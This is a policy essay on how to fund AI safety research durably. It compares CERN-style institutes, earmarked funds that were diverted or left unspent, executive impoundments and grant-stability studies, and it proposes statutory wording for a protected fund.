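Most proposals for something bigger borrow CERN's name. The psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus first floated the idea publicly at a 2017 summit in Geneva, according to GCSP, a Geneva security policy center. It has since come to mean very different things. Kevin Kohler of the Simon Institute, a think tank, cataloged fourteen such proposals in 2025 and sorted them into four groups, as Wallsten describes. *A CERN for AI is a distraction*, a post on the forum LessWrong, lists the four meanings:

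- a publicly funded counterweight to commercial laboratories
- an international institute that tests models for safety
- a way to make Europe competitive in computing
- a joint project to build frontier models

Only the testing institute would be mainly a safety body, though any of the others could do some safety research. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, combines several of these bodies in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*. He imagines a small but growing coalition of companies and countries that would build secure data centers, work together on safety and eventually develop AI well beyond human ability.

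*Building CERN for AI*, the most detailed plan, comes from the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank. It puts the cost at €30 billion to €35 billion over the first three years, including about €25 billion for data centers. The new institution would have about 3,000 staff. They would study how to make AI interpretable and reliable, and would also build large models, develop applications and work on hardware.

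The European Union, national governments and companies would provide the initial money, but the plan doesn't set how much each would owe. The institution would later earn some money by licensing its models and renting out spare computing capacity. Wallsten warns that large shared facilities invite political battles over funding shares and location, and leaving out the formula only postpones them.

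CERN's own shares give an idea of the sums involved. This table applies them to a fund of €100 million a year, close to what Obernolte wanted for CAISI, and to the full €35 billion plan. It assumes that CERN's 25 members would pay for everything:

| Country | Share of CERN dues, 2026 | Share of a €100 million yearly fund | Yearly share of the €35 billion plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 20.4% | €20.4 million | €2.4 billion |
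| United Kingdom | 15.1% | €15.1 million | €1.8 billion |
| France | 13.0% | €13.0 million | €1.5 billion |
| Italy | 9.6% | €9.6 million | €1.1 billion |
| Estonia | 0.2% | €0.2 million | €20 million |

The larger plan would cost these countries about nine times as much as CERN does, and its supporters would have to persuade finance ministers every few years because the chips last only about four. A €100 million fund would cost about one-thirteenth as much as CERN. That expense would be negligible for every government, but none would lose much by not contributing.

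The Centre for Future Generations wants long-term commitments and cites CERN as an example, but it misreads CERN's convention as requiring members to pay for at least seven years. The convention barred members from giving notice of withdrawal only during its own first seven years, which ended in 1961. A country that joins today can leave about as easily as Germany can, unless the council sets a minimum period for a particular program.

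The think tank recommends a Joint Undertaking, a partnership that would avoid the delay of a new treaty because the EU's governments can create it by a vote under existing law. They can dissolve it in the same way. EuroHPC, the Joint Undertaking that buys Europe's supercomputers, started work ten months after the European Commission proposed it. Hiring took longer, and EU auditors counted only 36 staff in their report on 2023.

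Money from the EU budget would be fairly durable. The EU sets spending limits for seven years at a time, with the next period starting in 2028. Member governments owe their contributions under EU law, with interest if they pay late, and the EU's court can rule against those that don't pay. When Britain left, it agreed to pay its share of earlier commitments. This is the strongest form of assessed contribution anywhere, but a safety fund would still have to compete with farming, defense and other programs for a place in the seven-year plan.

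Hoos and Irgens want a coalition of countries to found a CERN for AI as an independent organization that takes only public money, and they would not accept an EU body in that role. They complain that the Commission has used the CERN label for a set of supercomputers and ordinary research grants. They have a point about independence, since the Commission can redirect its own programs far more easily than it could redirect a treaty body.

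*A CERN for AI is a distraction* makes a more basic objection. It argues that the version with political support, a European laboratory trying to catch up with the leaders, would do little for safety, and that the main shortage is in enforcement, not research. It calls for a treaty that limits dangerous AI, followed by an inspection agency like the IAEA. A co-author of a paper supporting a CERN for AI also wrote, in a comment on Silicon Continent, a newsletter about Europe's economy, that they had moved away from publicly funded attempts to compete at the frontier.

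These are good reasons to doubt the €35 billion version. They are much weaker objections to a modest research fund, which would not need to train frontier models. Inspectors would also need tests that work, and developing those tests takes research. The Alignment Project could probably have used more money, though not a thousand times more, since it turned down 41 shortlisted proposals.

### The UN and the network of safety institutes

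The United Nations has no fund for safety research. Its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, established in August 2025, assesses existing evidence and does not produce new research, as Wallsten notes. Secretary-General António Guterres has proposed a Global Fund on AI of up to $3 billion, but it would rely on voluntary contributions and mainly help poorer countries obtain skills, data and compute.

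The international network of AI safety institutes, which first met in November 2024, has no common budget. At that meeting, governments and foundations announced more than $11 million for research on AI-generated content, and each kept control of its own part. The American part was $3.8 million from USAID, the foreign aid agency, which the next administration began dismantling about two months later.

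Neither the UN proposal nor the network has a formula that sets each country's payment. Assessed contributions for AI safety research are still only an idea.

### Is a treaty worth the wait?

A treaty takes years, and how many depends a good deal on the politics:

| Organization | First proposed | Treaty in force |
|---|---|---|
| WHO | 1945 | 1948 |
| IAEA | 1953 | 1957 |
| CERN | 1949 | 1954 |
| ITER | 1985 | 2007 |

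The Alignment Project awarded its first grants less than seven months after its launch. A treaty proposed today would probably produce no money before 2030, which is too late for a treaty to be the main plan if the next few years are the critical ones for AI safety.

But governments began funding CERN before its treaty was finished. In *An account of the origin and beginnings of CERN*, Kowarski traces the project from a 1949 message by the physicist Louis de Broglie to a short agreement in February 1952, which created a provisional council. Governments contributed money and goods to that council while they negotiated the permanent convention, which they completed in July 1953. Planning for the laboratory was well advanced by the time anyone owed assessed dues.

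The governments in the Alignment Project, Britain, Canada and Australia, could agree on a yearly total and suggested shares, as IAEA members do for their voluntary fund. If they split £30 million a year in proportion to the size of their economies, Britain would pay about £15 million, Canada £8 million and Australia £7 million. Britain already owes CERN more than six times the Alignment Project's whole first round. The agreement would not be binding, but a missed payment would be visible, and the other two countries could keep the fund going.

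Governments could also bind their successors without a treaty organization that charges dues. Since 2006 a group of countries including Britain, France and Italy has signed legally binding pledges, some lasting 20 years, to the International Finance Facility for Immunisation. The facility sells bonds backed by those pledges and spends the proceeds on vaccines right away. A government that broke its pledge would default on money that bondholders were counting on, which is much more serious than falling behind on WHO dues. The facility pays interest on its bonds, as California does on its research bonds.

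I think a small pool of countries with similar interests is more promising than a global one. It would be quicker to negotiate, and no member would have to provide a quarter of the money under a UN scale. It would not include the United States and China, where the leading developers are, but researchers can study open-weight models without either government's permission.

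## How is protected money taken away or left unspent?

A research fund can avoid abolition and still pay for very little research. Australian ministers left investment returns unspent for years, and the Commerce Department voided Natcast's agreement while the appropriation behind it stayed in place. Money reserved for nuclear waste, patents, emergency calls, smoking prevention and schools has been taken away or left unspent in other ways, most of which could also happen to an AI safety fund.

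### The Nuclear Waste Fund's $51 billion

In 1982 Congress made nuclear plant owners pay in advance for the disposal of their waste. They paid a tenth of a cent per kilowatt-hour into the Nuclear Waste Fund. The Energy Department was to start collecting spent fuel by January 31, 1998, but it never has. The Obama administration suspended work on the planned repository at Yucca Mountain in Nevada, and most of the fuel is still at the plants, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025).

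The fund has kept growing. The Department of Energy's *Nuclear Waste Fund (NWF) Annual Financial Report Summary* shows that plant owners have paid in $21.8 billion since 1983 and that interest and other income have added $37.3 billion. The balance was $51.4 billion in September 2025. In fiscal 2025 the fund earned about $1.9 billion, and the government spent $11.7 million from it, equal to 0.6 percent of that income, on program support and a technical review board.

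The Department of Energy can spend only what Congress appropriates from the fund each year. That was $12.04 million in both 2025 and 2026, and the department's *Nuclear Waste Disposal FY 2027 Congressional Justification* requests the same amount. Opposition from Nevada explains much of the low spending, but budget rules discouraged spending even before the repository stalled. The owners' fees counted as mandatory receipts, which reduced the deficit whether or not anyone built a repository. Spending the fees counted as discretionary, so under the legal limits on discretionary spending, every dollar for nuclear waste left a dollar less for other programs. The Cures Act account avoided this problem because Congress exempted it from the limits.

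A fund that needs a yearly appropriation can't spend its money when Congress does nothing, while other funds can keep spending until Congress stops them. The Universal Service Fund, which gets its money from the telecom charge the Supreme Court upheld in 2025, pays out billions of dollars a year without a yearly vote. A separate company administers it under the direction of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Universal Service Fund and Related FCC Broadband Programs*. Both funds have a dedicated charge and a stated purpose, but only the telecom fund regularly spends most of what it collects.

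### Patent fees and 911 charges

Diversion means using earmarked revenue for something other than its stated purpose. Congress diverted the Patent and Trademark Office's fees for years without ordering a transfer. The office has lived on fees since the early 1990s, but the U.S. Code's *Patent and Trademark Office funding* lets it spend them only in amounts "provided in advance in appropriations Acts". If the office collected $1.2 billion and appropriators let it spend $1 billion, they could count the other $200 million as savings and spend more on other programs without exceeding their limit.

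The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Patent and Trademark Office Appropriations Process* (2017) reports estimates of $680 million to $748 million for the fees withheld from the patent office between fiscal 1990 and 2004. It also cites the Intellectual Property Owners Association, which represents patent holders and counted another $261 million in 2010 and 2011. Defenders of withholding the fees argued that the office still had enough money to operate. Applicants replied that the office needed the fees to examine the applications they had already paid for.

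In 2011 Congress created a reserve fund, usable only by the patent office, for fees the office collects above its appropriation. The office still needs appropriators' permission to spend the reserve, but this arrangement has mostly worked. USPTO's *Budget Estimates, FY 2026* projected that $369 million would go into the reserve and come back to the office. In 2021 the office was still seeking $1.17 billion in fees collected before the reform, which did not recover them (Kass, 2021, *USPTO Eyes $1.17B In Unreleased Funds For Fee Relief*).

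The patent office also lost money after the reform. IPWatchdog's *Diversion of USPTO user fees is a tax on innovation* (2016) cites the owners' association's total of $409.8 million for 2010 through 2014, which implies about $149 million after 2011. Nearly all of that $149 million was due to sequestration, an automatic cut across many federal programs in 2013. Sequestration exempted "voluntary payments", but the White House budget office decided that patent fees didn't qualify. A compulsory fee on frontier developers would have an even weaker claim to that exemption. CAISI and the patent office belong to the same department, and the same appropriations subcommittees decide their budgets.

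States have diverted money more openly. Phone customers pay a monthly charge for the 911 emergency system, and a 2008 federal law limits the proceeds to 911 services. But the FCC's *911 Fee Diversion; New and Emerging Technologies 911 Improvement Act of 2008* explains that compliance depended on the purpose specified in the state's own law. A state could therefore permit other uses by adding them to that law.

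The law also required the FCC to name the states that diverted money. The FCC found that six states and one territory diverted $285 million in 2017, or 9.7 percent of all 911 charges. By 2023 only Nevada, New Jersey and New York were diverting money, a total of $215.7 million, or 5.35 percent, according to the FCC's *16th Annual 911 Fee Report* (2024). Publicity may have helped, but the FCC also adopted its own list of acceptable uses in 2021. An FCC commissioner wrote to the governors of New York, New Jersey and Rhode Island in 2019, and only Rhode Island has since left the list of diverting states. New York has been on that list from the start, according to the Empire Center's *The 411 on New York's 911 Skim*.

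California makes its 911 fees harder to divert by leaving little surplus to take. Each year it sets the monthly charge per phone line by dividing the 911 spending that lawmakers have authorized by the number of lines, with a cap of 80 cents. The charge was 41 cents in early 2026. This method doesn't guarantee that the state spends the money well. California expected a new digital 911 system to cost $132 million over five years, but it has spent $456.6 million since 2019 and doesn't expect to finish before 2030, according to the California Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026).

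### The tobacco settlement

In 1998 the largest American cigarette companies settled lawsuits from 46 states by agreeing to pay them about $206 billion over 25 years, and to keep paying after that. Many people expected the states to spend much of the money on preventing smoking, but the agreement did not restrict how legislators could spend it.

GAO reported in 2007 that the states had received $52.6 billion between fiscal 2000 and 2005, including about $16 billion that some of them raised by selling their rights to future payments. The states allocated about 30 percent of the total to health care, 23 percent to budget shortfalls and 3.5 percent to tobacco control. For fiscal 2024, the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, an advocacy group, estimated that states would collect $25.9 billion from the settlement and tobacco taxes and spend 2.8 percent of it on prevention.

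The states had a reasonable defense, since they had sued partly to recover what they had already spent on treating smokers and could regard the payments as reimbursement. A government that won damages from a frontier developer after an AI disaster could make the same argument. If it wanted the money to pay for safety research, the settlement would have to reserve a share for it.

### Do lotteries increase school spending?

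Legislators can also deliver earmarked money but cut the program's regular budget by the same amount, as happened at the BRAIN Initiative. One program is weak evidence that earmarks cause such cuts, because its regular funding might have fallen anyway. State lotteries provide a better test because states adopted them at different times, and some reserve the profits for schools while others put them in the general fund.

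The simplest studies follow one state over time. The economist Thomas Garrett reported in 2001 that Ohio's lottery had not increased education spending. But a single state offers no good comparison, so a recession or a change in enrollment could hide an increase caused by the lottery.

Economists later compared how school spending changed with lottery profits across many states and years, accounting for permanent differences between states and for changes in factors such as income. Neva Novarro estimated in 2005 that a dollar of lottery profits reserved for education raised education spending by 79 cents, while an unrestricted dollar raised it by 43 cents. In 2007 William Evans and Ping Zhang found that a reserved dollar raised school spending by about 50 to 70 cents.

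Earmarking seems to work only partly, because legislators appear to offset between a fifth and a half of each reserved dollar by spending less from other sources. Earmarks can also change who benefits. Elizabeth Bell and two colleagues found in 2020 that reserving lottery profits for higher education raised state funding for it by about 5 percent and more than doubled scholarships based on grades, while aid based on financial need fell by about 12 percent.

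The risk for AI safety depends on how much ordinary funding there is to replace. School budgets are much larger than lottery profits, so a legislature can offset every lottery dollar. CAISI has only $10 million a year, so a new $100 million fund would leave it at least $90 million better off even if Congress cut its whole appropriation. The fund could still displace NSF grants for safety research, or give Congress an excuse to refuse increases like the one the administration requested for 2027.

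### How the executive withholds money after the vote

After Congress appropriates money for research, officials can still hold it up at two stages. The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) must first apportion it, which means releasing it to the agency for particular purposes or periods. The agency must then commit it to contracts or grants before it expires. Under the Impoundment Control Act of 1974, the president may withhold money only in limited circumstances and must notify Congress.

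The Institute of Education Sciences, the Education Department's research arm, lost access to its money at the first stage. Beginning in 2025, OMB put hundreds of millions of dollars on "unallocated" lines, where the department could not spend it, according to *Restoring funding for Congressionally mandated education programs* (Allen, 2026). Allen's organization, Protect Democracy, sued on June 30, 2026, on behalf of a disability group, a teachers' union and others. In September, a government lawyer told the judge that the department intended to spend the money but should not be ordered to, according to Law360's *Ed. Dept. Says It Will Fund Research But Opposes Court Order*.

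The judge ruled against the government on September 17 (Lieberman, *Trump's Education Funding Maneuvers Were Illegal, Judges Rule*, 2026). The institute finished spending more than $170 million just before the money expired on September 30 (Lieberman, *Ed. Dept. Meets Research Spending Deadline*, 2026). The lawsuit probably helped, but the institute had to commit a large sum in a hurry, which is a poor way to choose research.

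The Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality lost money at the second stage. The health department laid off the staff who administered the agency's grants, and the agency then awarded fewer of them. GAO found that this was an illegal impoundment in *Department of Health and Human Services*, a decision issued on October 7, 2026, more than a year after the fiscal year in question had ended.

GAO's decision shows why programs like CAISI are at risk when Congress funds them through a lump sum. The agency has wide discretion over how to divide the money, and instructions in a committee's report are not legally binding unless the appropriation incorporates them. The agency must spend the money on something the appropriation covers, but not necessarily on the program the committee had in mind. Congress would protect CAISI better by specifying the program's amount in the text of the appropriation.

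Agencies have also canceled grants after awarding them. The National Science Foundation and the National Endowment for the Humanities canceled University of California researchers' grants that they considered related to diversity, equity and inclusion. An appeals court found that the cuts probably violated the First Amendment, and on November 16, 2026, the Supreme Court declined to hear the administration's appeal, according to The Dispute Index's *Supreme Court turns away Trump appeal on UC research grant cuts* (2026). In July, in a case brought by 23 states, a federal judge in Boston stopped the administration from using a clause about agency priorities to cut funding, including for scientific research (Casey, *Federal judge bars Trump administration from using obscure clause*, 2026).

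### Pocket rescissions

The 1974 act lets a president propose canceling money and withhold it for up to 45 days while Congress considers the request. If Congress does not agree in that time, the president must release the money. In a pocket rescission, the president sends the request so late in the fiscal year that the money expires before the 45 days are up. GAO's *What is a "Pocket Rescission" and is It Legal?* concluded in August 2025 that the law does not allow this.

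The Trump administration went ahead a few weeks later and canceled more than $4 billion in foreign aid. A lower court blocked the move, but the Supreme Court let the cancellation stand while the case continued. The Court accepted for the time being that the 1974 act probably barred the aid groups from suing. It also noted the possible harm to the president's conduct of foreign affairs and said its order was not a final decision.

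On September 25, 2026, five days before the end of the fiscal year, the administration used the practice again to cancel about $810 million from 11 accounts. The House was in recess until after the elections. GAO repeated that the practice is illegal, and OMB director Russell Vought called GAO "hyper partisan", according to Roll Call's *Trump's funding cancellation violates budget law, GAO says* (2026). Most of the money was for refugees and unaccompanied minors, not research, according to PBS News' *Trump administration uses rare authority to claw back nearly $1B in spending* (2026).

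States, education groups and housing groups sued within days, and one judge temporarily stopped $56 million in housing grants from expiring, according to Roll Call's *Court challenges mount over Trump's funding clawback* (2026). As of October, no court had upheld a pocket rescission on the merits, according to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Administration Again Illegally Impounds Federal Funds*. But the administration can still prevent the money from being spent if it expires before a court decides.

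This maneuver depends on an expiration date, which "no-year" money doesn't have. An administration can still leave no-year money unspent, with no deadline to force a decision. The education researchers got their money partly because everyone could see that it would expire on September 30. Congress may also be tempted to cancel large unspent balances by law. A safety fund would do best with money that never expires and a separate legal deadline for awarding each year's grants.

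### Which protections have held?

State constitutions offer the strongest protection, as long as the money reaches the fund. In 2000 Oklahoma's voters put a tobacco endowment into the state constitution. The endowment now receives three-quarters of the state's tobacco settlement payments, can spend only its earnings, and has grown to about $2 billion. Lawmakers can't take the capital by passing an ordinary law, but in 2025 they passed one to let politicians replace the endowment's directors at will, and the directors sued.

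In 2018, Connecticut voters approved a constitutional "lockbox" for transportation money, but it covered only money already in the transportation fund. Lawmakers were therefore able to postpone, the next year, a scheduled increase in the share of car sales tax that went into the fund. An amendment for AI research would need to set the tax or fee as well as how the proceeds are used.

Keeping money outside the state treasury does little to protect it if the legislature can undo the arrangement, as happened in Ohio. The state used an ordinary law to give part of its tobacco settlement to a prevention foundation with its own endowment. In 2008 the governor and legislators decided to spend about $230 million of that money on a jobs program. The foundation's board tried to move $190 million to a national anti-smoking charity, and the legislature abolished the foundation. The state supreme court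 unanimously sided with the state in 2010 because the legislature had never created an irrevocable trust.

Automatic release has a better record, but it can fail when an official has to ask for the money. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which supervises lenders, draws its budget from the Federal Reserve without an appropriation, and the Supreme Court upheld this arrangement in 2024. In February 2025 Vought, who was also the bureau's acting director, requested no money for the next quarter. The bureau's supporters had spent more than a decade defending it from Congress and had not planned for a director who didn't want the money. That July Congress used reconciliation to cut the bureau's funding cap by almost half. A judge later ruled that the bureau had to keep requesting money.

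Maintenance-of-effort rules, which require a government to keep up its own spending to receive other money, tend to protect that spending only up to the level they set. The federal stimulus law of 2009 gave states education money if they kept their own support at or above its 2006 level. King Alexander and three colleagues reported in 2010 that many states cut university funding almost to that level and then stopped. The rule prevented deeper cuts but let those states undo three years of growth.

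Lawsuits have had mixed results. Nuclear plant owners had contracts with the Energy Department, so they could sue it for failing to collect their waste. They have won more than $10 billion, which the government pays from general revenue, not from the Nuclear Waste Fund. In 2013 an appeals court told the department to stop charging the fee that went into the fund. But the lawsuits did not produce a repository. Patent applicants had no such contract, and one of them, Miguel Figueroa, lost his case in 2006 after arguing that diversion made the fees unconstitutional.

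In August 2025 the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that challenges to NIH grant cancellations belonged in the Court of Federal Claims, which can award money but usually can't order an agency to restore a grant. *The Crisis of Appropriations Law* (2026) notes that appropriations law is often exempt from judicial review. The California researchers did better because they based their case on free speech, but an AI safety researcher whose grant was cut for ordinary budget reasons could not make that argument.

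### Wording for an AI safety fund

SB 1047's fees would have needed a yearly appropriation, the same kind of condition that keeps $51 billion in the Nuclear Waste Fund. The fee provision in Obernolte and Trahan's draft is much better because it does not. It could still fail if a director collected nothing or OMB blocked the spending. A stronger version might read:

> The Secretary shall collect the fee each year. Amounts in the Fund shall be available until expended, without further appropriation or apportionment, and shall be exempt from sequestration. By June 30 of each year the Director shall award at least $100 million in grants for public AI safety research. Any eligible applicant may sue in a federal district court to enforce this section.

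The Nuclear Waste Fund is a precedent for the apportionment wording. OpenOMB's *Nuclear Waste Disposal* shows that the law exempts money Congress appropriates from that fund from OMB's control, so OMB could not put it on an "unallocated" line. Using "shall" for both collecting and awarding money matters just as much, because "may" would let an unwilling official do neither. The $100 million minimum would have to match the fee's likely revenue.

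The last sentence responds to the Supreme Court's doubts about whether private groups can enforce the 1974 act. Congress would give applicants an explicit right to sue under a different law, in a court that can order an agency to act. Judges might still refuse to choose between applicants, but they could order the director to hold a competition and spend the required sum.

The FDA's rule for protecting its regular appropriation might not work for CAISI. That rule stops drug fees if the appropriation falls too low, and it works because drug companies want their products reviewed. Frontier developers might prefer not to pay a fee, and under the same rule they could avoid it by persuading Congress to cut CAISI's $10 million appropriation. Congress could instead raise the fee by one dollar for every dollar it cut from the appropriation. CAISI's total funding would then stay the same, and developers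 would have a reason to lobby for its appropriation.

The fund should also avoid building up a large balance. California's method of funding 911 would suit it well, with a fee set to cover each year's planned spending and perhaps six months' reserve. At $100 million a year, the fund would hold at most about $50 million after paying its grants. That would be enough to keep researchers working through a dispute but would leave little for Congress to take when looking for savings.

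## What is lost when research money is locked in?

Rules that stop officials from raiding a research fund can also stop researchers from moving its money to better work. The argument against durable funding for AI safety goes like this:

1. Durable funding fixes research choices early.
2. The best choices in AI safety change quickly.
3. So protected money will keep paying for research that has become less useful, and this loss can exceed what stability saves.

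The danger is priority lock-in, where a research direction stays funded because the rules protect it, even after better uses for the money have appeared. AI clearly changes quickly, but it is much harder to show that durable funding requires fixed research priorities.

### How quickly does safety work go out of date?

ARC-AGI-3 is a reasoning test made of simple turn-based games that come without instructions, so the player has to explore each game to work out its rules and how to win. When ARC Prize (2026) released the test on March 25, humans scored 100 percent and frontier models 0.26 percent. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) described it as the only general test of AI agents that models had not yet largely mastered.

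GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7 percent on the standard setup by early September, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. In November its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 70 percent and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 reached 79 percent, the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz reported.

Scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark depend heavily on the setup. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the gain came from letting an earlier model keep its past reasoning and condense long histories. In *ARC Prize 2026*, Faisal (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 percent with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. But even on the standard setup, models went from almost complete failure to solving most of the test in eight months. A testing program that assumed in spring that models could not navigate an unfamiliar environment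 would have been out of date by winter.

Yearly budgets did not keep up either. The administration made its fiscal 2027 request for CAISI that same spring, and Congress still had not decided on it in December. An institute with guaranteed money and freedom to change its plans could have replaced its tests twice in that time. How fast a program adapts seems to depend more on who can change its plan than on how long its money lasts.

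Some safety research also stays useful much longer than a test does. Researchers wanted to know in 2023 how to tell whether a model was hiding something, and they still do. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that earlier versions of the test, which used fixed sets of puzzles, became easier to beat as developers trained models on similar material. A team that can keep writing new tests is therefore more valuable to a public institute than any particular set of tests.

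### How California's stem cell institute changed course

Durable funding does not always lock in priorities. CIRM was not a clear case of lock-in, even though voters had protected its money and meant it mainly for the embryonic stem cell research that the federal government was restricting.

Two events soon weakened the reason for that priority. In November 2007, teams in Japan and Wisconsin reported turning human skin cells into cells that behaved much like embryonic stem cells. In March 2009, President Obama lifted many of the federal restrictions.

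CIRM adapted fairly quickly. In October 2009 it awarded about $230 million to 14 teams trying to develop treatments, only four of which planned to use embryonic cells. In 2013 it committed $32 million to a bank of reprogrammed cells from about 3,000 people. The first CIRM-funded therapy to win federal approval, in 2026, uses a patient's own blood stem cells rather than embryonic or reprogrammed ones. Doctors remove the cells, correct a faulty gene in them and return them.

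The wording of the 2004 measure helped. It gave priority to "pluripotent" cells, which can develop into any tissue in the body. This covered the reprogrammed cells, which nobody had made yet. The measure also let CIRM fund a "vital research opportunity" outside its usual field if two-thirds of its scientific reviewers agreed, and CIRM used this clause in 2020 to support research on COVID-19.

CIRM still had to spend nearly all its money on stem cells and related work, whether or not another branch of medicine offered more. The 2020 measure let CIRM fund more genetic research but reserved $1.5 billion, more than a quarter of the new money, for diseases of the brain and nervous system. That reservation will be much harder to revise than a list of cell types. For AI safety, a law that funds research into "keeping AI systems under human control" would probably stay useful longer than one that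 specifies interpretability or a particular kind of test.

### The Human Brain Project

Europe's troubled Human Brain Project began in October 2013 as a ten-year program with a planned cost of about €1.2 billion, roughly half of it from the European Union. Its founder, the neuroscientist Henry Markram, wanted to simulate a whole human brain on a supercomputer. Many neuroscientists thought this was premature because nobody knew enough about how the brain's cells connect and what the connections do.

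The dispute became public in July 2014, after the project's leaders dropped a group studying thought and behavior from the core of their plan. More than 150 researchers sent the European Commission an open letter criticizing the project's narrow aims and its management, and hundreds more later signed. They threatened to boycott the project if the Commission did not review it properly before renewing its funding.

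In March 2015, a mediation panel led by Wolfgang Marquardt, the head of a German research center, largely agreed with the critics. It found that promises of a full simulation within ten years had raised unrealistic expectations and damaged the project's scientific credibility. The project dissolved its three-person executive board, which included Markram. It also brought back research on thought and behavior and shifted toward building shared tools and databases.

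The Human Brain Project had cost €607 million by the time it ended in September 2023, including €406 million from the EU. Its members had published thousands of papers, produced detailed maps of the brain and built EBRAINS, a computing platform that researchers still use, but they had not simulated a human brain. In *Nature*'s assessment of the project that year, Yves Frégnac, a French neuroscientist who had taken part and become a critic, complained that it had produced pieces of the brain but no picture of the whole.

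The EU had released only about €54 million for the first phase, which ran until March 2016, so the original plan controlled a small part of the eventual budget. The approaching renewal also gave the critics leverage. But the EU kept paying for the same flagship project for more than eight years after the panel had rejected its central promise. Neuroscientists outside the project could fairly ask whether it would have won the remaining €350 million in an open competition.

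The California Institute for Regenerative Medicine (CIRM) changed direction by choosing different grants, while the Human Brain Project had to rebuild both its leadership and its plan. Two cases can't establish a rule, but they suggest that how easily a program can change direction depends less on how long its funding is committed than on how much of the money is tied to one idea.

### What interruptions cost

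A government has to weigh the harm from locking research money in against the harm from unstable funding. Economists have measured part of the latter by studying delays at NIH, which awards grants for several years and then decides whether to renew them. A renewal can arrive weeks or months late, even when the research is good enough to continue.

In *Science, interrupted*, Tham (2023) tracked laboratories' spending from three months before a funding delay to a year after it. Affected laboratories cut spending by 50 percent over that period, and by more than 90 percent in the worst month. Most of the cuts came from paying staff less or paying fewer of them. Laboratories with other grants made smaller cuts.

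Even a brief funding gap can drive research staff out. *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps* (2024) examines what happened to people whose laboratories waited more than 30 days for a grant renewal. In laboratories that depended on one main NIH grant, the share of people without a job in the United States rose by three percentage points, or about 40 percent, though some of them had presumably gone abroad. Staff from these laboratories also saw their earnings fall by 20 percent relative to others. Delays of more than 90 days did no more damage than shorter ones. The researchers found no such effect on staff in laboratories with several of these grants.

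Gaps like this still happen. After the 2025 shutdown, one NIH institute warned it might leave as much as $500 million unspent because it had too few staff to process grants, according to HealthDay's *Drop in NIH funding delays thousands of studies*. The health department replied that funding had returned to its usual schedule.

A rough calculation can compare these losses with the cost of a fixed agenda. A 50 percent cut over 15 months equals seven and a half months of normal spending. If a laboratory suffers one such interruption every five years, it loses 12.5 percent of its research. Now suppose that its money is secure but its agenda can't change, and that the agenda loses the same share of its original value each year:

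| Value lost each year | Average loss over five years | Average loss over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 22.5% |
| 10% | 20% | 45% |
| 20% | 40% | 70% |

Over five years, locking in the agenda loses more value than the interruption does if the agenda's value falls by more than about 6 percent a year. Over ten years, the threshold is less than 3 percent. This comparison is crude because it ignores the people who quit and the possibility that a laboratory spends some of the delayed money later. But a fixed set of tests for frontier models surely loses value faster than 6 percent a year, so the argument against durable funding is right about money that can be spent only on those tests.

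### Do long grants make scientists less flexible?

Long grants can also make it easier to change the research. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) compared two groups of leading American biologists. The first group was 73 scientists appointed between 1993 and 1995 by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private charity. HHMI typically funds people for five years and renews them at least once, and it lets them drop a failing project without asking. The second group was 393 winners of early-career prizes who relied mainly on NIH grants, which pay for a specified project and usually last three to five years.

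HHMI chooses scientists who are already doing very well, so a simple comparison would have overstated its effect. The economists therefore gave more weight to prize winners who resembled the HHMI scientists in their earlier work, funding and career stage, and compared how each group's output changed. They estimated that an HHMI appointment raised a scientist's number of papers by 39 percent and nearly doubled the number that ranked among the most cited 1 percent. HHMI scientists also had more failures, publishing 35 percent more papers that did worse than anything they had written before their appointment.

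HHMI scientists moved further from their old subjects than the comparison group did. The topics of their later papers overlapped about 10 percent less with those of their earlier ones. A short grant for a described project can lock a scientist in more tightly than a long grant for a person. In 1980 NIH reviewers advised Mario Capecchi to drop a risky project on altering genes in mammals. He spent most of his grant on it anyway, knowing he would lose his funding if it failed, and later shared a Nobel Prize for the work.

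HHMI scientists had larger budgets and did not publish more papers per dollar, so money may explain part of the difference. Azoulay and colleagues also caution that a program for exceptional scientists may not work as well at a larger scale. The two groups' output began to differ only four or five years after the appointments. If the critical years for AI safety are close, grants that start in 2027 and show their advantage in 2031 may be too slow.

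### How much money does it take to change a scientist's topic?

A government might prefer to keep control of the agenda and pay researchers to switch topics when priorities change. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers 2020) estimates what that costs at NIH, where scientists can propose almost anything in the open competition or answer a targeted call that sets money aside for a particular topic. Myers used the text of scientists' earlier papers to measure how close each targeted call was to their past work. He then estimated how closeness and money affected their decisions to apply, accounting for the extra competitors that better-funded calls attract.

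Money had little effect on scientists' choice of topic. Myers (2024), in *The Economics of Science*, estimates an elasticity of about 0.1, which means that 10 percent more expected funding moves a scientist's topic by only about 1 percent. Scientists needed about four times as much expected funding to accept a project one standard deviation further from their past work. An agency could offer that by doubling both the size of the grant and the chance of winning it.

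A standard deviation is not very far. In one of Myers's examples, a team has tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys. A close next project would be a dengue vaccine trial in monkeys, and one at an average distance would be a vaccine for the monkey relative of HIV. Most people outside the field would call all three the same kind of research.

Paying scientists to change topics may still be worthwhile. Myers found that targeted calls attracted more productive scientists, which may have more than made up for the extra cost, and that those who changed topic tended to stay with the new one. AI safety researchers can probably switch more cheaply than biologists, because the same chips can run different experiments, while a single piece of biology equipment often costs over $100,000. But they too have spent years learning their subjects. An agency that rewrote its priorities after every new model would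 spend heavily to move researchers who had barely finished their last move.

### Keeping the money while changing the research

The simplest way to avoid lock-in is to fund an institution and let its scientists set the research agenda. This gives up some durability, because whoever appoints the director can change the work without changing the budget, as successive administrations have done at CAISI. CIRM's two-thirds rule is a reasonable compromise, because it let scientific reviewers approve work outside the institute's field but did not let a new governor impose such work alone.

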